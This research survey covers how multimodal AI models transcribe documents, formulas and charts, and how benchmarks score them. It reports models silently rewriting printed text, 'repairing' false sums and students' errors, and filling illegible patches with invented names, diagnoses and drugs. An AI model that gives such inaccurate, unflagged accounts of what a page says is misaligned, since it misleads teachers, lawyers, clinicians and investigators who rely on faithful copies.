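GDP.pdf can't show how many of the failures come from misreading the page, partly because each provider handles PDFs differently. Some may give the model the text stored in the file along with an image of each page, so the model doesn't have to read every word from pixels. Ignored footnotes are the most ambiguous case, because the model may have been unable to read the small print. Repeating the question with the footnote typed into the prompt would show whether that was the problem.

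## When do models write what they expect instead of what is printed?

If a letter contains the typo "prbolem", a multimodal model may transcribe it as "problem". Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, call this rewriting. Nothing in the transcript looks like an error, because the wrong transcription is more plausible than the printed text. Tests on clean pages can't reveal rewriting either, because there the expected word and the printed word are the same.

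### How expectation outvotes the image

An ideal reader would weigh the visual tokens against the language prior like this:

odds of "problem" over "prbolem" = (how well the image fits "problem" / how well it fits "prbolem") × (how likely "problem" is in this sentence / how likely "prbolem" is)

Suppose a page prints "prbolem". The image fits "prbolem" 1,000 times better than "problem", but "problem" is 100,000 times likelier in the sentence, so the odds are 100 to 1 in favour of "problem". A neural network doesn't compute the two factors separately, but training probably rewards a similar compromise, since a smudged word that looks like "problem" nearly always is "problem".

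If this account is right, models should rely more on expectation when they get less information from the image. Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, tested this on DeepSeek-OCR, which compresses a page into few visual tokens. They replaced words on 112 pages with similar-looking words that made no sense, such as "Squeaker" for "Speaker". Accuracy fell by 11 points in the mode with the fewest visual tokens, and by less than one point in the largest mode they tested. On pages of random letters, the smallest mode got 20% right and the largest 62%, while the traditional program PaddleOCR-v5 got 90%.

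Strengthening a model's language ability can also make it write what it expects instead of what is printed, as weakening the image does. In *LinguDistill* (2026), a small model misread 11 of 50 non-words after training meant to restore its language ability, compared with 4 without that training. For example, it read "PEAEC" as "peace".

### Altered words on sharp pages

Lee and colleagues built a benchmark, FaithC4, from 1,455 one-page documents of web text in English, Chinese and Korean. They altered about 5% of the characters on each page in one of three ways: scrambling the letters within a word ("standard" becomes "sdanartd"), swapping in lookalikes ("stsndord"), or swapping in random letters ("xkpmewqi"). Chinese has no scrambled version because it doesn't put spaces between words. The altered text is the reference, and the print is sharp enough for a careful person to copy every letter.

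They tested 15 systems. On the English pages, the alterations raised the word error rate by at most 0.7 percentage points for two traditional OCR programs and by 0.1 to 3.4 points for five specialised OCR models. The rate rose by 0.6 to 6.9 points for seven of the eight general models and by at most 0.2 for the eighth, Gemini 3 Flash. The table shows selected results for scrambled English words.

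| System | Type | Rise in word error rate (points) | Share of errors on scrambled words that restore the original | Errors on untouched words, relative to clean pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | Traditional | 0.2 | 0% | 1.4× |
| docTR | Traditional | 0.1 | 0% | 1.2× |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | Specialised | 0.6 | 16% | 2.5× |
| olmOCR-2-7B | Specialised | 3.4 | 59% | 9.0× |
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 0.1 | 0% | 1.2× |
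| GPT-5.4-mini | General | 1.9 | 24% | 3.4× |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | General | 3.3 | 31% | 7.3× |
| InternVL3.5-4B | General | 6.9 | 46% | 5.9× |

The rewriting rates are shares of each system's errors, not of all scrambled words, and every system copied most scrambled words correctly. olmOCR-2-7B got 4.8% of them wrong and wrote the original word in 59% of those cases, so it rewrote just under 3% of all scrambled words. InternVL3.5-4B rewrote nearly 5%, because it made more errors in total.

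Most of olmOCR-2-7B's errors were on words that had not been scrambled. An average English page has 599 words, of which about 44 are scrambled. The model got about two of those 44 wrong, and about 21 of the 555 untouched words, compared with two or three on a clean page. Lee and colleagues suspect that the two kinds of error share a mechanism, since models that rewrite more scrambled words also tend to make more errors on untouched words. But the count includes omitted words, so a model that skipped a line would produce the same pattern.

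The ranking of the three types is also less consistent outside English. In Chinese, Qwen3-VL-4B lost nothing, while the specialised LightOnOCR-2-1B lost 2.3 to 3.5 points. In Korean, Tesseract lost 3.6 points on random characters, though it already misread 40% of words on clean pages.

A capable language model doesn't necessarily restore scrambled words to their original spelling. None of Gemini 3 Flash's errors on scrambled English words did this, compared with 27% of Qwen3.5-4B's, although both models misread 0.35% of words on clean pages. Accuracy on clean pages is therefore a poor guide to how often a model rewrites. Larger models don't seem to avoid the problem either. Qwen3.5-9B made about a third as many errors on clean pages as Qwen3.5-0.8B, but scrambling lowered its score by nearly as much (1.6 points against 1.8). Lee and colleagues had no access to Gemini's internals, so its result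 doesn't show which part of its design or training made the difference.

### Does the model see the typo?

To find out where rewriting starts, Lee and colleagues compared Qwen3-VL-4B's internal vectors layer by layer. They asked the model to read one highlighted word on each of 500 English pages, in its original form and with scrambled, lookalike or random letters. The vectors for the original and altered words were almost identical up to layer 12 and began to diverge at layer 16. In the last layer, their cosine similarity was 0.60 for scrambled words, 0.47 for lookalike letters and 0.32 for random letters. The model rewrote 4.9% of the scrambled words, 6.0% of those with lookalike letters and none of the random strings, which resemble no real word.

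Of the 20 scrambled words that the model rewrote, 19 were in the quarter of cases where the last layer's vectors for the original and scrambled pages were most similar. Lee and colleagues conclude that rewriting occurs when an alteration barely changes the model's internal representation. But cause and effect are hard to separate here, because the researchers measured the vectors at the point where the model chooses the first token of its answer. If it is about to write "problem" for both pages, the vectors should be similar anyway.

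Shorter words were also rewritten more often. About 9% of words with four to six letters were rewritten (18 of the 20 rewritten words), compared with 3% of seven-letter words and none of the 138 longer ones. Lee and colleagues describe a sharp cutoff at eight letters, but they found only two rewritten seven-letter words, so the decline could equally be gradual.

The model paid more attention to the scrambled word's part of the image than to the original's in both early and late layers, so it wasn't ignoring that region, but this doesn't prove that it had read the letters. *DiploMat* (Kawakatsu and Ishiyama, 2026) provides better evidence. It composed false equations such as 37 × 9 = 533 from people's recorded pen strokes and counted how often models wrote the correct product, 333. Because models misread some handwritten digits anyway, *DiploMat* compared each count with the number of these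 "repairs" expected from the model's usual digit confusions.

Nine of ten open models made clearly more than twice as many repairs as expected from their confusions. GPT-6 Luna made 31 repairs in 900 readings, against 4 expected, and Claude Opus 5.5 made 11, against 1.6 expected. GPT-6.1 Sol made 10, against 2.9 expected, which is too few to be sure that it makes more than twice the expected number.

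They then put the same handwritten digit, pixel for pixel, into different equations. When models transcribed the whole equation, they wrote a different digit 2 to 29 percentage points more often if that digit made the sum correct. When asked only for the digit in that position, the effect shrank to between 0 and 4 points. The models could also copy false sums, correcting at most 0.7% of them when given typed text. So the models could usually read the digit, but the surrounding arithmetic changed what they wrote when they transcribed the whole equation.

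*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reports a similar pattern for visual details such as colour, which are present inside the model even when its answer follows the language bias. But errors that look alike can have different causes. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) compared each token's probability with and without the image on printed editions of Ancient Greek. When olmOCR-2-7B replaced a whole word with another real word, the image had contributed less than when the model confused similar characters, whereas for Qwen3-VL-8B the image had contributed more to the whole-word errors.

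### Text that nobody can read

A faithful model should leave a gap where letters are unreadable, as well as copying visible letters without rewriting them. *Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests this with KIE-HVQA, a set of 400 questions about identity cards, receipts, invoices and prescriptions on which some characters are blurred, covered or faded. A model should copy the clear characters, include damaged ones that a person could still recognise, and leave a space for the rest. If a smudge covers the "ti" in "Beautiful", the right answer is "Beau", a gap and "ful".

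GPT-4o scored 30.2 out of 100 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 35.0. Guessing doesn't explain all of the missing points, because GPT-4o scored lower on clear characters (22.8) than on damaged ones (36.1). The expected answer format may also have lowered its score.

Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, found the same behaviour on real documents. They ran 17 offline OCR systems on 175 microfilmed pages from the time of Uruguay's military dictatorship (1973–1985). Their main measure was the character error rate (CER), which applies the word error rate formula to characters. Qwen 3.6 had the best median, 1.72%, but a mean of 11.17%, because it failed badly on a minority of pages. The traditional program docTR had a median of 5.74% but a slightly lower mean, 10.23%.

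Some failures were obvious, such as pages where a model stopped early or repeated itself until it ran out of space. Others hardly affected the character error rate, but they matter because investigators use this archive to identify victims of state violence. Models added people to lists of names, even where the text was clear, and replaced people and countries with others in mostly legible passages. They also filled unreadable patches with fluent text instead of writing "[ilegible]" as instructed. Different models filled the same patch with different words, which suggests that the words came from the language prior. Gardella and colleagues illustrate these failures without counting them, so it isn't clear how common they are.

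People tend to leave gaps where models guess. *WildHandBench* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested people and 18 models on 500 handwritten documents. One was a clinical note with a diagnosis of acute inflammation of the intestine and nearby lymph nodes. The human reader put question marks for most of the diagnosis, while Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote diverticulitis and polyps. Gemini also named two drugs, one with a dose, where the note only said to continue the oral medication.

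The team also used a separate language model to check whether each wrong passage was more probable than the correct one. This was true of 63% to 91% of the models' errors and 49% of people's. The difference comes from tables and formulas, since on free text the human rate was 67%, within the models' range of 53% to 84%.

### Where rewriting helps and where it harms

A model's expectations are useful when the image is poor and the reader wants to know what the writer meant. Specialised OCR models usually beat general ones on printed pages, but the six best models on WildHandBench were all general, perhaps partly because a stronger language model is better at working out ambiguous characters. In the *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* (2026), language models corrected OCR output without seeing the page. They helped most when the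 output was moderately or very noisy, and sometimes made nearly correct text worse. The corrections are probably worth the occasional damage for someone searching old newspapers.

A lawyer may need the exact misspelling in a contract, and a teacher needs the pupil's mistake. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026), a student wrote 3 + 2 = 6, and GPT-4.1-mini silently corrected it in one of three transcriptions. An automatic grader working from that copy could not have found the mistake. Archives may also need unusual wording preserved, but when a calligrapher copied a famous Chinese poem with two characters in reverse order, Gemini 3.1 Pro restored the textbook version.

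Codes and serial numbers are harder because models have no familiar word to fall back on. Lee and colleagues had models find random product codes in 150 real documents. Small general models reading the page images directly had a median score of 69%. The median was 94% when an OCR system transcribed the pages first and Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked out the codes. Some of that gap is probably due to Claude, which may be better at finding the codes.

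### Prompts and training against it

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to correct anything. This stopped GPT-4.1-mini from changing the student's sum in repeated runs. On FaithC4, it cut Qwen3-VL-4B's loss on scrambled pages from 2.0 to 1.1 points, but raised its error rate on clean pages from 0.29% to 0.66%. In documents with few typos, the instruction could therefore add more errors than it prevents.

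Changing how the model chooses tokens is less reliable. Karamolegkou and colleagues tried two methods that favour tokens whose probability depends on the image. One reduced the errors of two Qwen models in Greek but increased them in Arabic, while the other reduced them in Arabic but made no significant difference in Greek.

Kawakatsu and Ishiyama showed models handwritten sums one symbol at a time. This prevented many repairs, but the share of correct sums that models transcribed perfectly fell by 24 to 85 percentage points. They also fine-tuned three models on true and false sums, which eliminated most repairs in one model but made all three worse at transcribing other formulas. When they added ordinary formulas to the training data, the models no longer got worse at other formulas and still made fewer repairs, but none improved enough to pass their test.

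Training on whole pages has achieved more. He et al. fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on damaged text, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to leave gaps instead of guessing. The model scored 58.1 on KIE-HVQA, and its scores on ordinary reading tests changed little. However, its training data included receipts from one of the collections used for that benchmark, which may have raised its KIE-HVQA score.

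*HunyuanOCR-1.5* (2026) introduced CHAOS-Bench, which changes one letter in two or three words on each page and measures how many of the altered words a model copies as printed. The best model in that comparison kept only 14%, far worse than the results on FaithC4, probably because changing one letter leaves a word much closer to the original than scrambling it does. Ordinary typos are often this small, so FaithC4 may understate the problem.

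*Improving OCR Faithfulness via Gated and Attenuated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that, on the same test, Qwen3.5-2B kept 4% of the altered words at first, 38% after fine-tuning, 51% after reinforcement learning and about 60% once guidance from a second model was added. Reinforcement learning also raised its OmniDocBench score from 80 to 91, so the model did not get worse at parsing as it learned to copy more faithfully.

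Fine-tuning a model on hard-to-read text doesn't necessarily make it invent fewer words. In *Hawkeye* (2026), a model got stuck repeating itself on 14% of video frames with small print before such training and on 7% after. Excluding the frames where it repeated itself, the share of invented words was about the same as before.

Changes to the vision encoder have helped less so far. In *MonkeyOCRv2* (2026), an encoder that also learned to reconstruct images during pretraining improved the CHAOS-Bench score by 2.6 points. Qwen3.5-2B gained much more from training on faithful transcription, although the two results come from different models.

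## Where do models go wrong on formulas?

*EDU-CIRCUIT-HW* (2026), a test of how well models read handwritten university coursework, includes a student solution that gives a resistance as (1/8) / (1/8 + 1/16) ohms. The paper shows a misreading of it as 8 / (8 + 16). This keeps every 8 and 16 in the right place but drops the "1/" from each term, which halves the resistance from 2/3 to 1/3 ohm.

Much of a formula's meaning depends on where its symbols are placed. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Qwen3-VL for Handwritten Mathematical Expression Recognition* (2026) points out that a fraction bar or superscript can change the whole expression even when the model recognises every symbol. It also notes that the reading order isn't always horizontal. For instance, a sum has its limits above and below the sign.

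The most important symbols in a formula are often the smallest, such as subscripts. On an A4 page scaled to 1,024 pixels wide, a lowercase subscript in 10-point type is about five pixels tall, and i differs from j mainly by a tail two pixels long. Context rarely helps to tell them apart, because xᵢ and xⱼ are both valid notation, whereas a misspelled word like "prbolem" has only one sensible reading.

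### One formula, three outputs

Suppose a page prints the rule aₙ₊₁ = 2aₙ, which makes each term of a sequence twice the one before. The answer key writes it as `a_{n+1}=2a_n`. The table shows how three possible outputs score on text comparison (one minus the normalised edit distance, or NED) and on CDM, which typesets the output and the answer key and compares the printed symbols.

| Output | What it prints | Edits from the key | 1 − NED | CDM |
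|---|---|---|---|---|
| `a_{n+1}=2a_n` | aₙ₊₁ = 2aₙ | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| `{a}_{n+1}=2{a}_{n}` | aₙ₊₁ = 2aₙ | 6 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| `a_n+1=2a_n` | aₙ + 1 = 2aₙ | 2 | 0.83 | 0.75, or 1.00 if the position check fails |

The second output is correct, but its extra braces count as six edits. The third ends the subscript too early, which turns "the next term" into "this term plus one", so the equation holds only when aₙ is 1. Text comparison therefore ranks the wrong formula above the correct one.

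CDM should catch the mistake. Both formulas print the same eight symbols, but the + and the 1 have moved, so CDM should discard those two pairs and keep six, for a score of 12/16. However, its position check sometimes fails. Horn and Keuper (2025), in *Benchmarking Document Parsers on Mathematical Formula Extraction from PDFs*, found formulas that got full CDM scores despite misplaced subscripts and superscripts. They also found the opposite error with formulas written in Unicode characters instead of LaTeX, which CDM can't process even when they are accurate.

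Horn and Keuper tried a language model as the grader instead. Thirty people rated 250 pairs of original and parsed formulas from 0 to 10, with three people rating each pair. The correlation with the human ratings was 0.78 for the best language models, 0.34 for CDM and about zero for text comparison. CDM's correlation would probably be higher on formulas in general, because the researchers left out every pair that both CDM and the language model scored as perfect. The human raters also disagreed with one another. In one case, where a parser garbled one of two large numbers, CDM gave 0.929, the language model gave 3 out of 10, and the three people gave 1, 3 and 9.

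### Near-perfect scores on generated pages

Horn and Keuper then used GPT-5-mini to grade more than 20 parsers on 100 generated pages. They drew 2,052 formulas at random from a collection of 319,000 on English Wikipedia, after removing trivial ones such as x² + 1. A program placed the formulas among filler text in four languages, varied the fonts, margins and columns, and typeset each page with LaTeX, so the correct answer for every formula was known exactly.

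Four systems averaged above 9.6 out of 10: Qwen3-VL-235B (9.76), Gemini 3 Pro (9.75), PaddleOCR-VL (9.65) and Mathpix (9.64). GPT-5 mini came twentieth, below PyPDF, a free tool that copies the text stored in the PDF without processing the page image. The top systems probably lose points through a mixture of small slips and a few bad failures, since Horn and Keuper report that even the top parsers occasionally make severe errors. A system that got about 49 of the 2,052 formulas completely wrong and the rest right would also average 9.76.

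The test is easy in some respects. The pages are sharp, and although they are new, language models have almost certainly seen Wikipedia's formulas in LaTeX during pretraining. Prior exposure to a formula helps a model somewhat when a subscript is hard to read.

### Much lower scores on PureDocBench

Gemini 3.6 Flash has the best formula score on PureDocBench, 77.8 out of 100, averaged over the clean, digitally worn and recaptured ("real") versions of each page. GLM-5.3-Flash follows with 77.4. These are CDM scores, which are on a different scale from the 9.76 given by Horn and Keuper's grader. But the breakdown by page type in *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* suggests that the choice of pages matters more than the choice of scale.

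| Pages | Gemini 3.6 Flash, clean | Gemini 3.6 Flash, real | TeleOCR, clean | TeleOCR, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 94.2 | 94.4 | 94.6 | 82.3 |
| Education | 89.9 | 84.6 | 83.6 | 66.4 |
| Business | 70.5 | 65.5 | 83.6 | 54.7 |
| Finance | 53.4 | 53.8 | 61.6 | 51.1 |
| Technical | 40.2 | 34.6 | 53.7 | 32.5 |
| All ten page types | 78.3 | 76.3 | 82.3 | 64.7 |

On clean academic pages, which most resemble Horn and Keuper's, the two benchmarks nearly agree for some parsers. dots.ocr scores 9.43 out of 10 on one and 93.2 out of 100 on the other, and MinerU2.5 scores 9.17 and 91.2. They agree less on MonkeyOCR-pro-3B, which scores 9.25 and 77.9. But dots.ocr falls to 33.8 on the second benchmark's clean finance pages, and a difference in scoring between the benchmarks can't alone explain that 59-point drop.

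Recaptured images lower scores less than a change of subject does, at least for the best general models. Gemini 3.6 Flash loses two points between clean and recaptured images and 54 between academic and technical pages. TeleOCR is more sensitive to recapture, losing nearly 18 points.

It is less clear why finance and technical pages are so hard. Part of the reason may be that models read the formulas correctly but don't mark them as formulas. On clean technical pages, Gemini 3.6 Flash scores 93.8 for tables and has a text error of only 0.15, so it can evidently read the page. Horn and Keuper found that parsers often leave out formula markers when an expression is simple enough to type as plain text, such as a + b. They argue that rule-based scorers like OmniDocBench's, which PureDocBench uses, then fail to match the output to the answer key. If technical and finance pages contain many short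 expressions, a correct reading could score close to zero.

Scores for some page types also rest on very few formulas. On the legal and government pages, Qwen3-VL-4B scores 4.1 on clean images and 94.8 on digitally worn ones. Wear doesn't make formulas easier to read, so the gap probably arises because the category has only a handful of formulas and one of them determines the score.

Some errors are plainly misreadings, though. A formula on a page about insurance mathematics contains ₜV̄, where the t to the lower left of the V marks the time at which actuaries value a policy's reserve. Nanonets-OCR2 turned the subscript into a division by t, producing a well-formed formula that gives a different amount of money for every t except 1. Subscripts on the left are rare outside actuarial work, so the model may have replaced an unfamiliar arrangement with a common one. FD-RL read the thickness range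 δ3–δ50 as 53–550, mistaking each delta for a 5. Both images were clean, and a reader without the originals would have no reason to doubt either output.

PaddleOCR-VL's results show how much a test's set-up can matter. The developers' own paper, *PaddleOCR-VL* (2025), reports a CDM of 0.945 on 1,050 formulas already cropped from OmniDocBench pages, so the model didn't have to find them. A later version, PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, scores 53.9 out of 100 on PureDocBench's clean whole pages, with 81.6 on the academic ones and 13.3 on the technical ones. In the cropped-formula test, all seven systems did worse on Chinese pages than on English ones. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, for example, scored 0.957 in English and 0.792 in Chinese. PureDocBench is mostly in Chinese and English, so its Chinese pages may lower its scores further.

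### Formulas in worn and photographed papers

Most older research exists only as scans, and Horn and Keuper's test does not include scans. PureDocBench's 180 academic pages are the nearest substitute, because their worn versions include imitations of old scans and faxes.

Worn pages barely lower leading general models' formula scores. GLM-5.3-Flash scores 95.7 on the clean academic pages, 95.1 on the digitally worn ones and 92.6 on the real ones, and Kimi K2.6 does about as well. Specialised parsers lose more. MinerU2.5-Pro drops from 93.5 to 90.0 and then 82.4, and Dolphin-v2 from 88.9 to 80.6 and then 57.3.

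A model with a high average score can still make serious errors. On one photographed page, a model added a minus sign before the entropy term in an exponential, although it had copied the clean version correctly. If that term were 5, the factor would change from about 148 to about 0.007. CDM counts the added sign as one extra symbol. On a page digitally altered to look worn, another output stopped in the middle of a proof and omitted the section after it.

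These pages are modern layouts with simulated or recent damage. Papers from the 1930s have hand-set type, uneven ink and notation no longer in use. PureDocBench acknowledges that its method covers historical books poorly. Scores in the nineties on academic pages shouldn't be assumed to apply to these older papers.

### Handwritten formulas

Handwriting lowers the scores much further. *OmniHandwritingOCR* (Guo, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) tested 13 systems on 77,572 images of handwriting, about half of which are multi-line formulas. Most of the formulas come from more than 6,000 mathematics answer sheets by real students. The table gives 1 − NED as a percentage.

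| System | Single line | Multi-line, easy | Multi-line, medium | Multi-line, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 93.6 | 88.8 | 68.7 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.2 | 79.6 | 73.8 | 50.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 63.1 | 71.7 | 71.5 | 55.8 |
| GPT-4o | 52.0 | 71.2 | 61.2 | 29.6 |
| PaddleOCR-VL | 50.0 | 55.9 | 58.2 | 41.8 |
| MinerU2.5 | 24.4 | 11.6 | 17.8 | 16.2 |

Skill with printed formulas doesn't carry over to handwriting. PaddleOCR-VL, third on Horn and Keuper's generated pages, scores only half the available marks on single handwritten lines, and MinerU2.5 scores a quarter. Some document parsers insert so much text that their character error rate exceeds 100%. DeepSeek-OCR's is 155% on single lines, even though the scorer cuts off long outputs.

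Models score lower on hard formulas than on easy ones for several reasons. In the newly collected set, the hard formulas are mostly long derivations and average 13 lines and 489 characters, against about four lines and 157 characters for the easy ones. They also contain a LaTeX command every 19 characters instead of every 38. A model therefore has more fractions, superscripts and aligned steps to get right, and more chances to write the correct formula in different LaTeX from the answer key. Guo and colleagues compare LaTeX as text, so they penalise these differences as well as real errors.

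The choice of images also affects the comparison. The benchmark leaves out public images that Qwen2.5-VL-72B read well, which puts that model at a disadvantage on single lines. GPT-4o's errors made up half of the difficulty score, so the hard set consists partly of formulas that GPT-4o misreads. Kimi-VL's 93.6 may also be inflated, since the single-line images are all public and could be in its training data. None of the 13 systems is among the leading models of 2026, so the exact numbers are probably out of date.

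The kinds of error are more likely to last. The answer key keeps students' mistakes, but Guo and colleagues saw models correct them, add plausible steps the student never wrote, and drop symbols that were hard to read. A model usually can't infer from context whether a subscript is i or j, but each line of a derivation constrains the next, so a model that knows algebra can work out what the student should have written and write that instead.

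### Formula data made from LaTeX

Early systems for handwritten mathematics split an image into symbols, classified each one and then worked out how they were related. Neural networks replaced these steps by translating the image directly into LaTeX, and training them took many images labelled with the correct LaTeX. LaTeX documents supply these easily, because a program can typeset a formula's source and keep the source as the label.

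The best-known early collection is im2latex-100k, which Deng and three colleagues published in 2017 with 103,556 formulas from academic papers. According to *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), they scored outputs by matching the rendered images pixel by pixel and by measuring text overlap with BLEU. Later collections were larger and more varied. UniMER has about 1.1 million formulas, and its 23,000-formula test set ranges from simple printed expressions to complex handwritten ones. MathWriting has 649,000 handwritten formulas. CSFormula adds physics and chemistry, and tests models on formulas in single lines, paragraphs and whole pages. Over the same period, scoring moved from BLEU to comparing rendered images.

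Labels taken from LaTeX sources vary because authors spell the same printed formula in different ways. A model trained to reproduce each label exactly is therefore penalized for some correct readings, as the second output in the first table was. Developers can reduce this problem by rewriting all labels in one standard spelling.

The choice of documents may matter more. Researchers and Wikipedia editors write in LaTeX, but insurers and engineering firms mostly don't, so collections built from LaTeX sources will contain far more formulas like those on academic pages than like a thickness range on a parts list. This fits the results on PureDocBench, where Gemini 3.6 Flash scores 94 on academic pages and 40 on technical ones. If missing training data explains part of this gap, the missing data is images of non-academic pages. But the scorer's failure to match plain-text outputs would produce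 the same pattern, and separating the two explanations would require grading the technical pages by hand.

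## Where do models go wrong on charts?

Models now do well on the chart tests that researchers relied on until recently. In 2024, GPT-4o answered 47.1% of the reasoning questions correctly on CharXiv, a test built from 2,323 figures in arXiv papers. *Chartography* (Garre, Mutty and colleagues, 2026) puts the best score in July 2026 at 93%, and Mercor lists one of 95.3%.

Comparing 47% with 93% may overstate the improvement, because the 47% is GPT-4o's score on reasoning questions alone, and Garre and colleagues don't specify which kind of question their 93% refers to. CharXiv also has four descriptive questions for every reasoning question, on basics such as axis labels, and GPT-4o already got 84.5% of those right. Mercor's leaderboard covers both kinds, and GPT-4o's combined score would have been about 77%.

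Two other tests show a similar rise from a later start.

| Test | Charts | Score at release | Best score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartMuseum | 928 charts from the web | about 63% (best model) | 86% |
| ChartQAPro | 1,341 charts, including dashboards and infographics | 55.8% (Claude Sonnet 3.5) | 72% |

Garre and colleagues say the best models have little left to gain on the older tests. They attribute many of the remaining errors to mistakes in the answer keys, but don't count those mistakes. CharXiv leaves less room for improvement than ChartMuseum or ChartQAPro. The ChartMuseum leaderboard lists human accuracy at 93%, seven points above the best model, and the top score on ChartQAPro is only 72%.

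Models score about ten points lower on Mercor's private extension of CharXiv than on the public version, but the top model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, still scores 86.4%. Training on public questions therefore doesn't explain most of the progress.

### Printed values and estimated values

A model can get a number from a chart in two ways. If the chart prints the number above a bar or beside a point, the model only has to transcribe it and match it to the right mark. Otherwise it has to estimate the value from the mark's position. Suppose a point lies at height y on the image, between two ticks at heights y₀ and y₁ that stand for the values v₀ and v₁. On an ordinary axis, the point's value is

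v = v₀ + (v₁ − v₀) × (y − y₀) / (y₁ − y₀)

If the ticks for 20 and 40 are 80 pixels apart and the point is 28 pixels above the lower one, its value is 20 + 20 × 28/80 = 27. A model that mistakes the upper tick for 30 will get 23.5, however well it judges the position. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, the formula becomes

v = v₀ × (v₁ / v₀)^((y − y₀) / (y₁ − y₀))

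On a logarithmic axis, a point halfway between 10 and 100 has a value of about 32, but a model that treats the axis as linear will answer 55. A multimodal model doesn't necessarily do either calculation, since it can also write a number straight from the visual tokens. But Garre and colleagues list using the wrong tick interval and assuming the wrong kind of scale among the likely reasons for the wrong values they saw.

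Models have relied for years on the numbers printed on charts. Using the 2023 test ChartBench, Xu and colleagues found that scores fell sharply when they removed the data labels. Models at the time mostly read the labels instead of estimating values from the marks.

*ChartMuseum* later distinguished between questions that a reader can answer from a chart's text and questions that depend on what the chart looks like. Models got about 90% of the text questions right but did worse on the visual ones, on which people scored 98.2%. In the paper's experiment on synthetic charts that can only be solved by looking, models got worse as the charts became more complex, while people hardly did.

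High scores on the older tests don't guarantee that a model can estimate a value. According to Garre and colleagues, most CharXiv answers are values labeled in the figures, and ChartQAPro accepts any number within 5%. ParseBench uses ordinary bar, line, pie and combination charts but accepts only estimates within 1%, and the best score on it in July 2026 was 65%. So models also struggle with common charts when a test requires precise values.

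### One hundred questions from professionals

The older tests also cover few kinds of chart. *Multimodal Information Fusion for Chart Understanding* (Yi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists about twenty types, each with its own rules for what the marks mean. Some of the largest early datasets, such as FigureQA (1.6 million questions) and PlotQA (28.9 million), consisted of charts drawn by plotting software and questions written from templates.

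For Chartography, Surge AI asked clinicians, engineers, scientists and financial professionals for a chart from their field and a question like those they answer at work. The 100 charts include survival curves, candlestick price charts, contour maps of wind speed and electrical engineers' frequency plots. Eighty-one came from online sources such as Wikimedia and the US standards agency NIST, and the authors drew the other 19. Three more experts checked each question.

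Each author also worked through the solution step by step and set a range of acceptable answers for values that a reader has to estimate. These ranges vary widely with the chart. For a question about the temperature at which a compound forms in a magnesium alloy, the range is 330 to 370 °C, or about 6% either side of the intended 350. For a height of about a metre on a pediatric growth chart with fine gridlines, it is half a centimetre either way, or 0.5%. Of the answers, 51 have at least one such range, 25 are exact numbers and 24 are categories, such as a list of compass directions. If a question has several parts, the model must get all of them right.

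Garre and colleagues tested 18 models from eight developers, many of them at two levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning a model writes before answering. Each of the resulting 30 configurations attempted every question 20 times, with no tools for cropping or enlarging the image. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash graded all the answers, including its own, against the experts' ranges without seeing the charts. Because the ranges were explicit, it had little room to favour its own answers.

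The best configuration, GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, was right 45.0% of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 35.9%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 34.8% at its highest setting. Nine of the 30 configurations scored below 15%, and Mistral Large 3 came last with 9.0%. Muse Spark 1.1, the leader on Mercor's private charts, scored 24.4%.

These scores have a margin of error of about one point either way. If GPT-5.6 Sol had a 45% chance on every question, 2,000 independent answers would give a margin of about 2.2 points, twice the published 1.1. The smaller margin is consistent with a model that nearly always passes some questions and nearly always fails others. Such a model's mistakes would be mostly systematic, so asking it again would rarely help. The margin covers only reruns of the same questions, so it leaves out the uncertainty from testing on just 100 questions, as GDP.pdf does.

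The 45% figure is a poor estimate of how often models misread professional charts in general. Surge AI kept only questions that at least one leading model had failed, as it did for GDP.pdf. The company also sells expert-made data to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in showing what models can't yet do. It has released the questions, images and grading code, so anyone can check whether the ranges are fair. The results are from July, and Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists vision among the model's improvements, so the best score has probably risen.

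### Thin marks and wrong positions

Garre and colleagues read through failed answers and grouped them into recurring types, without counting how many fell into each.

Models overlook marks that are thin, faint or partly covered. A Sankey diagram shows each flow between categories as a band, with wider bands for larger quantities. On a question about the flows into one sector, every model found the largest band but missed three thinner ones beside it, and so answered incorrectly.

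A wind rose, a circular chart with one bar for each compass direction, produced a similar mistake. The length of each bar shows how often the wind blows from that direction, and its coloured segments divide that time by wind speed. One model was asked for the three directions with the most time above 8.5 metres per second, which are south, south-southwest and west. It answered south, south-southwest and southwest, although southwest has almost no time above that speed and west has a visibly longer segment. Garre and colleagues think that the model focused on the lower left of the rose. The model may also have relied on what is typical, since strong winds tend to come from one side and its wrong answer is an unbroken run of neighbouring directions.

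Models frequently choose the right curve on a chart but read the wrong value from it. One question uses a growth chart from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, on which each curve follows one percentile of children's heights as they age. It asks for the 50th-percentile height of a four-year-old girl, to the nearest half centimetre. Reading across from the middle curve at age four gives 101.0 cm, and the accepted range is 100 to 101 cm. One leading model followed the correct curve but answered 101.5 cm.

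The model missed by half a centimetre, which is only about three pixels on an axis that fits 120 cm into 700 pixels. The reference answer differs by the same amount between sources, since Surge AI's announcement of the test gives it as 100.5 cm, with the same accepted range. A doctor could use the model's answer for many purposes, but a strict pass rate counts it the same as a wildly wrong one.

But a looser tolerance of 5% would accept anything from about 96 to 106 cm. That range also includes the 25th and 75th percentile curves, so a model could follow the wrong curve and still pass.

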